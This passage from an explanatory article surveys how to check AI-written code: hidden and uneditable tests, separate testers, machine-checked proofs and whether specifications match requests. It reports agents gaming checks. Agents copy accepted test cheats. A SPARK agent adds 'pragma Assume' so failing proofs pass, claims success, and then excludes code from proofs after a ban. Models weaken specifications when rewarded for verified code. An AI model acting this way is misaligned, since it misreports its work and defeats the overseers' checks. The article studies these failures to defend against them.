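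Starting a new conversation also reduced cheating. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2.

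The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying cheats than a GPT model, so the ranking may depend on the task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a faulty test, so the percentages don't show how often models cheat in ordinary projects.

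### Taking the checks out of the author's hands

One way to reduce cheating is to hide some of the tests from the agent. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives agents tests that contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks, presumably because they could no longer use the tests to work out what the program should do.

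The harness can give the agent some of that information by naming the hidden tests that its submission failed. Cuadron and Gupta found that naming the failed tests once helped two models as much as about three rounds of feedback saying only that verification had failed. An agent could eventually tune its code to those tests too, so some should stay secret until the end.

Merely knowing that a hidden check exists may change what an agent does. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Luu describes an agent that spent a month speeding up a text-search engine and tuned it heavily to the one benchmark it could see. After he told it that he had a second one, it made the improvements general enough to do reasonably well on both. This is a single case, but the warning took little effort.

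A second remedy is to let the agent read the tests but not change them. In *ImpossibleBench* this restored performance on ordinary tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, though they could still write code that recognized particular test inputs. GenDB-V applies the same idea to proofs. Ordinary software generates the statement the agent must prove, and the agent can't edit it. A fixed rule that covers every valid input is much harder to game than a list of examples, which the agent can memorize.

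The third is to have somebody else write the tests. The best evidence is the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, in which a new conversation with the same model was enough to produce the rise from 14% to 25%. *ExecCritic* (2026) builds this separation into a harness, where one agent writes tests without seeing the attempted repair and another revises the code but can't change the tests. The paper acknowledges that both agents can still misread the request in the same way, as separately written programs did with the circle mistake. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) adds that the tester can pick up the builder's misreading from the code, the builder's explanation or the builder's existing tests, so the harness should hide all three from the tester.

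The separate tester then has only the request to work from. If the request is only "move money from one account to another", the tester has little more reason than the builder to test for overdrafts, unauthorized users or power failures.

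## Machine-checked proofs written by AI

Property-based tests and fuzzers try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs to `transfer`. A proof can cover all of them because it treats the balance and the amount as unknowns. In formal verification, a computer also checks the reasoning, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

### How a proof about a program works

The author first writes a contract for each function. The precondition must be true when the function starts, and the postcondition must be true when it returns. A contract for `transfer` could be:

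```text
Before:  no balance is below zero
After:   the total of all balances is the same as before
         no balance is below zero
```

Suppose account A holds *a*, account B holds *b* and the amount is *m*. After the first line of the original function, A holds *a* − *m*, and after the second, B holds *b* + *m*. Together they hold (*a* − *m*) + (*b* + *m*) = *a* + *b*, so the total is unchanged whatever the three numbers are.

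The rest of the proof fails because it needs *a* − *m* ≥ 0, and the precondition guarantees only that *a* ≥ 0. The counterexample *a* = 100, *m* = 150 leaves A with −50, which is the overdraft bug. If *m* is negative, B's balance, *b* + *m*, can also fall below zero.

The later version of `transfer` returns early, without changing any balance, if the amount is zero or less or exceeds the balance. Otherwise, 0 < *m* ≤ *a*, so neither balance can end up below zero. The proof must also cover a transfer from an account to itself, where the balance goes from *a* to *a* − *m* and back to *a*. A tester could easily forget this case, but the checker would reject a proof that left it out.

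The author could instead keep the two-line function and add "the amount is between zero and A's balance" to the precondition. The proof would then succeed, but every call to `transfer` would need a proof that the new condition holds.

A payroll program might loop through three transfers or three million, so a proof can't follow them one at a time. Instead, the author states a loop invariant, a rule that holds before and after every pass. Here the rule could be that the total is the same as at the start and no balance is below zero. The proof shows that the rule holds before the first pass, and that if it holds before any pass, it also holds afterward. The rule must therefore hold when the loop ends. A separate argument shows that the loop does end, for example because each pass leaves one transfer fewer to make.

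The loop's proof uses only the contract of `transfer`, not its code. Engineers use this separation to divide the proof of a large program into manageable parts.

### Solvers, proof assistants and bounded model checkers

Dafny, a programming language with built-in contracts, and SPARK, a form of the language Ada for critical software, rely on automatic solvers. Their tools turn the program and its contracts into many small logical statements, called proof obligations. A solver such as Z3 then searches for values that make each statement false, and if it establishes that none exist, the obligation holds. Solvers can often prove simple obligations without help, but for harder ones the program's author must supply loop invariants and intermediate facts. As Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains, most developers have never learned the logic this requires. Solver proofs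 can also be fragile. The presentation Lean (2026) reports that minor edits to the code broke whole-program proofs made with Z3. An agent that edits code constantly may therefore have to keep repairing its proofs.

With a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, the author writes out the argument, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. This method can prove statements that the solvers can't, but it takes far more writing. The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler.

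A bounded model checker examines every possible execution up to a limit, such as five passes through each loop. For the payroll program, it could cover every list of up to five transfers, with every possible amount, but it would miss a bug that appears only with a sixth. It needs no loop invariant, and when it finds a violation, it reports the exact inputs that cause the violation.

### Why an unreliable prover can be safe

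Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, even though they make mistakes in long arguments. A sound checker never accepts an invalid proof, so a nonsensical one wastes only the time taken to reject it, and the agent can try again.

A sound proof checker has a large advantage over a reviewing model when an agent can keep resubmitting a change until it passes. Suppose the model wrongly approves a particular faulty change 5% of the time. If its verdicts are independent, the change has a 64% chance of getting through within 20 attempts. With the proof checker, the chance stays at zero however many times the agent tries, provided the agent can't alter the statement it has to prove.

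Kleppmann also argued that, for most software, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. The operating system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009, and its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. If models make proofs much cheaper, many more programs become worth verifying. Kleppmann expected people to stop reading AI-written code, as they have stopped reading the machine code that compilers produce.

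When he made this prediction in December 2025, an expert still had to guide the process. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early version of Claude Code that completed many complex proof steps alone but needed a person to manage the project.

A failed proof is much less informative than a successful one. The program may have a bug, or the agent may not have found the right argument. In the payroll example, suppose the loop invariant covers only the total. The invariant is true and the program is correct, but the proof fails because the next call to `transfer` also requires that no balance is negative. A solver may also run out of time on a true statement. A harness that treated every failed proof as a bug would produce many false positives. A counterexample is better evidence of a bug, although the rest of the program may never supply those inputs.

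### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

Most software has no formal specification, but many open-source libraries have fuzz tests. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes whatever bytes it receives to the library. The test implies a simple requirement that no input should crash the program. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, published the results of proving such requirements instead of testing them.

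Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs for 123 libraries that Google's OSS-Fuzz service already fuzzes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and show that, for each one, the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

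The researchers compiled each entry point and its library into machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design. They used a mathematical model of the processor, the relevant behaviour of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. Claude wrote the proofs about the machine code, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), 900 times the length of the 2009 proof of seL4. OpenNET's Russian account of the project, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is about 33 lines per instruction, and a single line of C often becomes several instructions. Nobody could review so much text, but the proof assistant's kernel can check it. The seL4 proof established much more, because it showed that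 seL4 does what its specification requires, not merely that it doesn't crash.

While attempting proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing (testing with random inputs) had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Others were logic errors. This is strong evidence that proof attempts find bugs that survive years of fuzzing. Where Claude changed the code before completing a proof, the proof applies to the repaired version, so users benefit only once they have that version.

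Claude failed to prove some of the programs it tried correct. Anthropic is publishing specifications for these, and nobody yet knows whether the programs have bugs or the proofs just haven't been found. It is also publishing proofs for programs that needed no changes. Outsiders can run the checker on these proofs instead of relying on the company's account of its own model.

The main limit is the property being proved. The two-line `transfer` would satisfy it unless someone added an assertion that no balance may fall below zero. The proofs also don't cover library functions that the entry points never reach, multithreaded programs, libraries loaded at runtime, or faulty hardware.

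Two smaller parts of the project covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compressed data format, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it followed a formal description of how CPython, the standard version, behaves. The proof could not show that this description was accurate, so the researchers compared Claude's interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were in known edge cases.

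Earlier, ten agents had built and proved the compression program lean-zip, according to kirancodes.me. The 123 libraries Claude worked on already existed, and nobody had written them with proofs in mind. The researchers worked on the compiled code, so they did not have to rewrite the libraries in a language designed for verification.

### Security software in SPARK

Agents can also write new software and prove it as they go. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes this approach at the German security company secunet. Agents wrote cryptographic routines, several network protocols and a messaging program in Ada, mostly in its SPARK subset. Philipp switched from Codex with GPT-5.5 to Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to reduce costs, and saw no change in quality. A supervisor chose between designs and reviewed specifications but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps for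 these programs.

The agent worked in a loop, writing tests, contracts and code, then running the tests and SPARK's proof tool, GNATprove. When a proof obligation failed, the agent had to decide whether the cause was a real bug, a missing condition, a weak loop invariant or a limit of the solver. It tried simple repairs first, such as narrowing the range of values a variable could hold, before giving the solver more time. The agent wrote proofs in Isabelle for two obligations that were too hard for the automatic solvers.

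The finished collection, which includes a small data structure that a person wrote, has 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 proved obligations. But the proofs vary greatly in strength. For some routines, including the widely used encryption standard AES, they show that the code computes the right function. For all the newer algorithms meant to resist quantum computers and all the network protocols, they show only that the code has no run-time errors, such as numbers too large for the space reserved for them or reads outside an array. The high number of proved obligations therefore doesn't mean that most functions give correct results.

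Philipp estimates that supervising the AI agent took 20 to 40 times less human work than writing comparable proofs by hand. The estimate is based on one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, which took a junior SPARK developer about six weeks and the agent's supervisor about six hours. Those times give a factor of 40, which falls to about 20 when review and preparing the agent's instructions are included. Philipp treats the comparison as illustrative, and the factor could be quite different for an experienced developer or another program.

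In an early version of another encryption scheme, the agent failed to prove some obligations, so it added `pragma Assume`, an instruction to accept a statement without proof, and then reported success. GNATprove worked correctly, but the agent had changed what it was checking. In `transfer`, this would be like assuming that the amount never exceeds the balance, which would make the proof succeed and leave the overdraft in place.

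A person noticed, and Philipp banned this use of the instruction. The agent then began using a different setting to exclude whole pieces of code from the proof. Philipp couldn't ban that setting outright because some code, such as code for network connections, needs it. The ban relies on written instructions and human review, so it is much weaker than the proof checker. For the case that Kleppmann describes, the harness must control the proof's assumptions and which code the proof covers, as well as the checker.

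The code still had several defects even though every proof obligation held. The agent swapped two values in the formula for deriving encryption keys in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. No contract had covered the order of the values. When Philipp tested the code against OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, the connection seemed to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed. Tests with standard data showed that the FrodoKEM code was correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Philipp also used separate tools to check whether the time a routine takes could reveal a secret key, because a proof about a routine's results doesn't cover its timing.

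### Letting agents guide a bounded model checker

Contracts are a large part of the work in SPARK, and ordinary C code has none. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BMC-Agent, a system in which agents propose the contracts and a bounded model checker tests them, one function at a time.

Suppose `transfer` were part of a C program in which every caller checks the balance first. BMC-Agent would proceed roughly like this:

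1. An agent reads the function and its callers and proposes a contract.
2. The model checker finds that moving 150 from a balance of 100 breaks it.
3. The system checks whether any caller could supply those values, and tries to reproduce the failure by running the code.
4. If no caller can, an agent proposes a stricter precondition, that the amount must not exceed the balance.
5. A solver tests the new precondition against the known callers. If one of them can violate it, the system rejects the change, because it would hide a real bug.

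The last step matters because an agent could otherwise make any counterexample disappear by assuming it away, much as the agent did in SPARK.

Sun and colleagues ran BMC-Agent on the kernel of VibeOS, a small operating system written with substantial help from AI. The model checker produced 3,670 counterexample records for 600 functions. Merging and filtering reduced these to 43 reports, and the researchers confirmed 21 as real bugs. FM-Agent, a comparable system without a model checker, produced 120 reports, of which they confirmed 20. BMC-Agent therefore wasted much less of a reviewer's time, although about half of its reports were false positives. However, it missed all six confirmed bugs in which a function broke its documented behaviour, such as by reporting success after a partial failure, while FM-Agent found them all.

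On 29 Linux driver tasks with known faults, the model checker CBMC found 10 of the faults on its own and 18 when BMC-Agent guided it. On a sample of 27 simpler tasks that CBMC already handled well, BMC-Agent made no difference. Most of the improvement evidently came from dividing large programs into parts that CBMC could handle.

By 23 November 2026, Linux maintainers had accepted 14 of the 42 fixes the researchers proposed. The accepted fixes are better evidence than the VibeOS count because the maintainers judged them independently. Many of the fixes were for drivers that failed to restore a device's clock or power settings after an error, which a memory checker would not detect.

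A clean result from BMC-Agent is weaker than one of Claude's proofs in Rocq because BMC-Agent checks the code only up to a chosen limit and against a contract that a model guessed. If the model guesses that overdrafts are allowed, the function can pass with the bug still in it.

### Ten small Python programs

Some recent results look much worse. *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, a much older model than today's best, translate ten short Python functions into WhyML, a language for verified programs, and add specifications. When the prover rejected a result, it returned its error messages and the model tried again, with up to ten attempts in total.

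Nine of the ten programs passed. Functions with only simple branches took 1.5 attempts on average, and those with `for` loops took four. A function that adds up a list needed all ten attempts, and the model never proved bubble sort, a basic sorting method. About half of the errors came from gaps in the model's knowledge of the verification system, such as using nonexistent libraries, and about 30% were mistakes in WhyML's syntax. Most of the difficulties therefore came from the model's unfamiliarity with the tool, which better documentation or a newer model might fix. Ten programs are too few to estimate the success rate reliably.

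A more lasting problem is that the proofs are about the translation, not the Python program. For a binary search function, the model failed to reproduce Python's floating-point numbers, tried real numbers, and finally used integers. The prover accepted the integer version, but that proof doesn't show how the original function handles fractions. The list-adding function passed only after the model replaced the loop with a different method.

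Newer tools and agents do better at writing specifications. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested Claude Code on CLEVER, a set of programming problems in Lean, and found that it wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of them.

### What a proof costs

These projects proved very different things, and they counted their costs in different ways.

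| Project | What the checker established | Reported effort or cost |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 in 2009 | A small operating system kernel meets its specification | 20 person-years |
| Category Labs in July 2025 | In a model of the system, accepted transactions can pay their fees | 4 person-weeks |
| FrodoKEM by hand | No run-time errors | About 6 weeks |
| FrodoKEM by an agent | No run-time errors | About 6 hours of supervision |
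| Anthropic and Theorem | No crashes at 239 entry points for inputs under 64 MB | A few weeks |
| BMC-Agent on VibeOS | Bounded checks of 600 functions | About $90 in model use |

The work on the 239 entry points took a few weeks of calendar time, not person-weeks, and Anthropic's account of the project names 15 authors. The researchers estimated BMC-Agent's cost of about 15 cents per function from the 43% of model calls whose usage they had recorded. Philipp reports that the first version of FrodoKEM, another encryption scheme and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros in model costs.

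Category Labs did its proof when agents were much less capable, so the same job would probably take less time now. The evidence supports Kleppmann's prediction that the cost would fall sharply. That evidence is strongest for proofs that code doesn't crash, where the same simple requirement works for hundreds of programs. But a company that wants to prove its payroll software follows its rules still has to pay someone to write those rules down precisely.

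Describing software formally can help find bugs before a proof is complete. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal description of a software kit, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs, including some bugs that depended on the timing of operations.

### What people must still trust

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technology but isn't confident in a system just because someone calls it formally verified. People use the phrase for very different guarantees, and verified systems can still have bugs. Every proof also depends on a trusted base, the set of things that must be right for the proof to apply to the real program.

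The checker, or kernel, is usually the safest part because it is small and a second kernel can check the same proof. According to the Lean project, disagreements between independent kernels have exposed bugs that neither would have caught alone. Two kernels could still share a mistake. Tools that rely on automatic solvers require more trust, because a solver is a large, complicated program and the user often has to assume its answer is correct.

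If the proof is about source code, the compiler is also part of the trusted base. Philipp's programs go through an ordinary compiler, and a compiler bug could produce faulty machine code from a verified program. Engineers can avoid this risk by using a verified compiler such as CompCert, where one exists for their language, or by verifying the machine code directly, as Anthropic and Theorem did.

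A proof about machine code instead depends on an accurate model of the processor and the operating system. Most servers and personal computers use x86 processors, and few use RISC-V. The x86 version of a library consists of different instructions, so a proof about the RISC-V version doesn't strictly apply to it. The x86 instruction set is also harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what the two security companies believe is the first published machine-checked proof to cover a complete, ordinary x86 program running on Linux. They combined leading AI models with expert guidance, and aim to develop a method that engineers can reuse for other programs.

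The proofs don't cover any part of the system outside the formal model. In Philipp's collection, that includes network connections and the source of random numbers, which cryptography depends on. For the repaired `transfer`, the contract specifies only what must be true when the function returns. If the power fails between the two writes, the function never returns, and the money disappears even though the proof is still valid.

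## Whether the specification says what was wanted

The contract for `transfer` leaves out more than power failures. It requires only that the total stays the same and that no balance ends up below zero, and this function meets both conditions:

```python
def transfer(source, target, amount):
    return
```

A function that does nothing changes no balance, so the proof is short and valid. A function that checked the amount and then sent the money to the programmer's account instead of B would also pass. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so an agent that writes both can make the same mistake in each and still produce a valid proof.

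### Too weak or too strong

A specification can allow results that nobody wanted or forbid results that are good. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) defines these errors precisely. Let *R* be the set of input-result pairs that the request allows, and *S* the set that the specification allows. The specification is sound if it allows no wrong results (*S* ⊆ *R*) and complete if it allows every right one (*R* ⊆ *S*). It is faithful if it is both sound and complete (*S* = *R*).

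The contract above is unsound, because it allows a transfer of 10 that leaves both balances unchanged. A stronger postcondition would be:

```text
After:   if the amount is above zero and the source can cover it,
             the source has lost the amount
             the target has gained the amount
             no other balance has changed
         otherwise no balance has changed
```

This rules out the empty function but makes the contract too strong. In a transfer of 10 from an account to itself, the same balance would have to end up both 10 lower and 10 higher, so no correct program can satisfy the contract. The failed proof would at least alert somebody to the problem, which wouldn't happen if the contract were too weak.

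The stronger contract still permits the theft. `transfer` doesn't receive the caller's identity, so a contract about its inputs and results can't restrict who may call it.

An impossible precondition is worse, because it makes any claim provable. Tolmach and Klaus describe an example from the benchmark FaithformBench, in which researchers gave a model the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model wrote the claim in Lean but made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement covers no cases and a proof checker will accept a proof of it.

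### Three meanings of "verified"

People who report that a program is verified may mean only that the verifier accepted it. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from whether the program's postcondition refers to the specification and whether the specification matches the request.

They first rebuilt a 2025 system by other researchers, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler turns it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each of the 164 short problems in HumanEval. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1%. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that used a rule defined in the specification. On two other sets of problems, the share using such a rule was 2.7% and 2.3%. Without a postcondition, Dafny can still prove, for example, that a program eventually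 stops, but not that its answers are right.

The 1.9% is easy to misread because the original system wasn't designed to state postconditions. The example in its prompt has none and instead lists expected results, which Dafny assumes during the proof and tests only when the program runs. A postcondition can also be meaningful without referring to the specification. This check rejects one that says the result equals 2 × *x* but accepts a rule called "Correct" that is always true. Most of the programs were probably fine, since 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's ordinary tests, but the proofs did little to ensure this.

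Vempaty and colleagues found the same weakness in an early version of their system. About 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted didn't refer to the specification. The only condition on one component's result was that it not be negative, which a program that always returned 0 satisfied. The system now rejects such components, so the researchers could test what goes wrong even when every proof refers to a specification. They used two sets of Rust problems, one from *VeriContest* (2026), a collection of programming-contest problems with specifications and proofs.

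| Problems | Attempts | Fully verified | Verified but failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode part | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

The researchers didn't diagnose each failure, but a weak specification is the obvious possible cause. For example, a specification for finding the largest number in a list might accept any result that isn't negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would satisfy it. Some failures could also come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests.

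Programs that passed the hidden tests often had poor specifications too. Of the 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that passed, only 535 also passed all the benchmark's checks, which include running the postcondition on right and wrong results. The other programs may work today, but if an agent later breaks one, the proof may still succeed.

### Models that rely on their own specifications

In 2025, models were worse at writing proofs than at writing code or specifications. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) gave models 189 programming tasks in Lean and scored the code, specification and proof separately. With one attempt at each, the best general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks, a sound and complete specification for 52.3% and a successful proof for 4.9%.

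*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a model has to build on its own specification, which separate scores don't show. It uses 400 problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. The model reads a request, writes a specification that it can't change later, and then writes code to satisfy it. For an attempt to count as a success, the verifier must accept the code, and the specification must cover every requirement on a hidden list that people wrote.

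On average across four models, the verifier accepted 71.0% of the programs, but only 44.1% of all programs were accepted with a specification scored as complete. Nearly two in five of the accepted programs therefore had specifications scored as incomplete. The scoring gives no credit for parts of a specification that its tools can't analyse, so it may count some good specifications as incomplete. In one case, a function was supposed to return *x* if a flag was true and *y* if it was false, but the model specified only the true case.

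A verifier's acceptance can be a poor guide to whether a program is a full success. In Rust, the verifier accepted 91 of Kimi-K2.7-Code's 100 programs when the model wrote the specifications, and also 91 when experts wrote them. Of the 91 accepted with the model's own specifications, only 57 were full successes.

Asking the models to list the requirements before writing the specification raised the average share of requirements covered from 71.6% to 77.6%. But the share of accepted programs fell from 71.0% to 65.6%, probably because fuller specifications are harder to prove. If a harness scores an agent only on finished proofs, the agent will do better by leaving requirements out. Letting the models repair their code after a failed proof raised the share of full successes to 49.1%.

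Existing code can mislead a model that writes a specification for it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 faulty C programs and the original requests, without saying that the programs were faulty. A specification faithful to the request should make the proof of a faulty program fail. The researchers could classify the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of the programs. That is a low estimate, because their method couldn't classify many of GPT-5.5's more complicated specifications and they had turned off the models' extended reasoning.

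The verifier rarely accepted a faulty program. With GPT-5.5's specifications, it accepted 33 of the 903 faulty programs. In 27 of those cases, the specification described what the faulty code did instead of what was requested, like the test that expected a balance of −50. In the other six, the specification was too weak to expose the fault. Results barely improved when the models worked out the conditions from the request before they saw the code.

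### Ways to check a specification

The most direct way to check the specification is to try it on results already known to be right or wrong. Suppose A holds 100 and B holds nothing. The last column shows whether each of five possible results satisfies the original contract, "the total is unchanged and no balance is below zero".

| Request | A and B afterwards | Right result? | Original contract |
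|---|---|---|---|
| Move 10 | 90 and 10 | Yes | Accepts |
| Move 10 | 100 and 0 | No | Accepts |
| Move 10 | 90 and 0 | No | Rejects |
| Move 150 | 100 and 0 | Yes | Accepts |
| Move 150 | −50 and 150 | No | Rejects |

The second row exposes the weakness. A list of right results alone would have missed it, because the contract accepts all of them.

Agarwal and colleagues did this for 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces. They extended Verus, a verifier for Rust, so that it could run a specification on a particular input and result. Many of their wrong results came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, compared with 57.8% for the next best model, GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% without the invalid inputs and wrong results.

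Asking a model to review specifications was less reliable. GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed 191 of its own faulty specifications and approved 49 of them (26%). It could often solve the problem even when its specification was wrong, writing a correct Python program for 153 of 187 such problems.

Running a specification isn't always easy. In Lean, checking a single result may require a proof. *AuXSpec* (2026) uses postconditions that a computer can execute to get feedback with less work. Someone also has to know the right results, and contest problems come with far more known results than most business software does.

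Planted faults, as in mutation testing, can also expose a weak specification. If the verifier still accepts `transfer` after its body is replaced with `return`, the contract is too weak. An agent can automate this test by trying to write the most useless program that still satisfies the specification. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier system, AlphaVerus, that does this because a model rewarded for verified code will otherwise learn to weaken the specification.

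Amster and colleagues built a tool that translates the specification back into English. One model, which is not given the request, describes what the specification guarantees, and a second model compares that description with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the first item from a list, but the first model described the result as containing everything except the last item, which made the mistake obvious.

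The separation matters because a model that has just read "remove the first item" is likely to read that into the specification. On a set of Dafny contracts, the tool missed 5.5% of the wrong ones and incorrectly flagged 8.3% of the right ones. A single model that saw the request and the contract together, with the same hints about what to look for, missed 7.7% and incorrectly flagged 14.4%. All the wrong contracts had passed Dafny's verifier. The benefit may not last as models improve. A stronger model did about as well in one step as with the tool, although the researchers tested it only with a version of the tool in which the second model also sees the contract. The contracts were short, and the researchers had planted the mistakes.

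A harness can also have a model write the specification twice, in two formal languages, and accept it only if a solver proves that the two versions are equivalent. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) proposes this as an alternative to voting among several specifications, because voting fails when most of them share a mistake. A misreading that appears in both versions would still go undetected, as the circle mistake did when agents wrote the same program in different languages.

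None of these checks can find a rule that is missing from the request. If the user never mentioned overdrafts, the English description can match the request perfectly because neither covers them. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is right, so tools should make it easy to ask them. For example, an agent could describe a request to move 150 from an account holding 100, show the two possible outcomes and ask which is correct. A bank employee can answer that in seconds without reading any logic. But the agent has to think of the question, so it won't ask what strangers may do if it never considered them.

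### One rule for many programs

People don't have to check a separate specification for every program if one rule covers a whole class of tasks. The proofs for 123 libraries worked this way, since "no input crashes the program" can be specified without knowing what each library does. *lf-lean*, from Theorem Labs, which worked with Anthropic on those proofs, applies the idea to code translation, with the rule that the translated version must be equivalent to the original. A person reviews a generator program once, and it then produces a precise theorem stating this requirement for each new piece of code.

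Theorem used it to translate all 1,276 statements in a textbook on logic and programming from Rocq to Lean. AI agents translated 97% of them and proved the translations correct without help. Six difficult statements blocked the rest. People spent about 15 hours solving those six, and the agents then finished the job. The company estimates that doing everything by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years.

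Even this general rule was hard to get right. Any two true statements are equivalent under the usual mathematical definition, so "True" would have been an acceptable translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". Theorem had to require that the parts of the two statements also match.

The same approach could cover making programs faster and refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does. But as with the translation of Bun, the new version would keep any mistakes in the original's logic.

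### Has the difficulty moved?

Tolmach and Klaus report that after Boris Cherny described the 16 fixes that came from formalizing a software kit, some readers concluded that verification now took only a prompt. Others replied that nobody knew what such proofs verified. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues optimistically that AI can automate the hardest and slowest part of verification, so the method can finally spread. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) argues that people could then review a 25-line specification instead of 5,000 lines of code.

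Tolmach and Klaus, who write for Runtime Verification, are glad that proofs now take less work, but think the difficulty has moved to specification and modelling. They point out that a proof checker can't ensure that the specification matches what people wanted or that the formal model matches the code. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how Etcd, a database, keeps its copies in agreement, it produced essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for matching the real code.

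*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that proofs have become easy. When VeriContest appeared in May 2026, the best model tested, GPT-5.5, could write a proof for 13.95% of the problems in one attempt, even when given the specification and the code. By October, agents running Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems for all 1,007 problems, at a median cost of $1.20 each. These agents could run Lean and revise their proofs, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but proof is no longer the obstacle on problems of this size. GPT-5.5 had written acceptable specifications for 48.31% of the problems, and the Claude agents didn't have to write any from scratch. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their results carry over to customers' code, where somebody must write the specification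 first.

Tolmach and Klaus's company sells this kind of expertise, but the evidence supports them, at least for small programs. These numbers may overstate the gap, because the studies of specification writing used older models than the successful proof run. Models will probably keep getting better at turning a clear request into a precise specification, but they can't read a rule from a request that doesn't contain it. For large programs, proof can still be the obstacle, as it was for the libraries that Claude failed to prove correct.

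If proofs are easy to produce and specifications are not, people should spend their time on the specifications. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends carefully reviewing and testing specifications, including by fuzzing, before relying on AI-written proofs.

### What people can specify in advance

Some software has a specification before anyone writes the code. A decompression program must follow a published format, and an encryption routine a published standard. A presentation by Lean quotes Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." That is especially plausible in cryptography, because the standards are exact. The contest problems in these benchmarks are similar, since each has a complete written statement and a large set of tests.

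In an online shop, by contrast, much of the code passes information between a database, a web page and a payment company. No postcondition can capture whether customers will find the checkout page confusing, and the owners often discover what they want only after trying a version they don't like. The payment company may also change how its service behaves, and then a proof that relied on the old behaviour no longer applies.

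The shop can still benefit from a partial specification. It can require that no order is charged twice, that customers can't see one another's addresses, and that a sale and the change in stock are recorded together or not at all. These rules stay the same when somebody redesigns the checkout page. They also cover many of the most serious defects, so the shop can prove that its code follows them, or test this heavily, while leaving the rest of the design unspecified.

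Even a short rule involves decisions. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything about it, somebody has to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations can be interrupted. Somebody writing the rule "no order is charged twice" has to decide whether two identical orders a minute apart are a mistake or intentional.

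## Checking for security flaws

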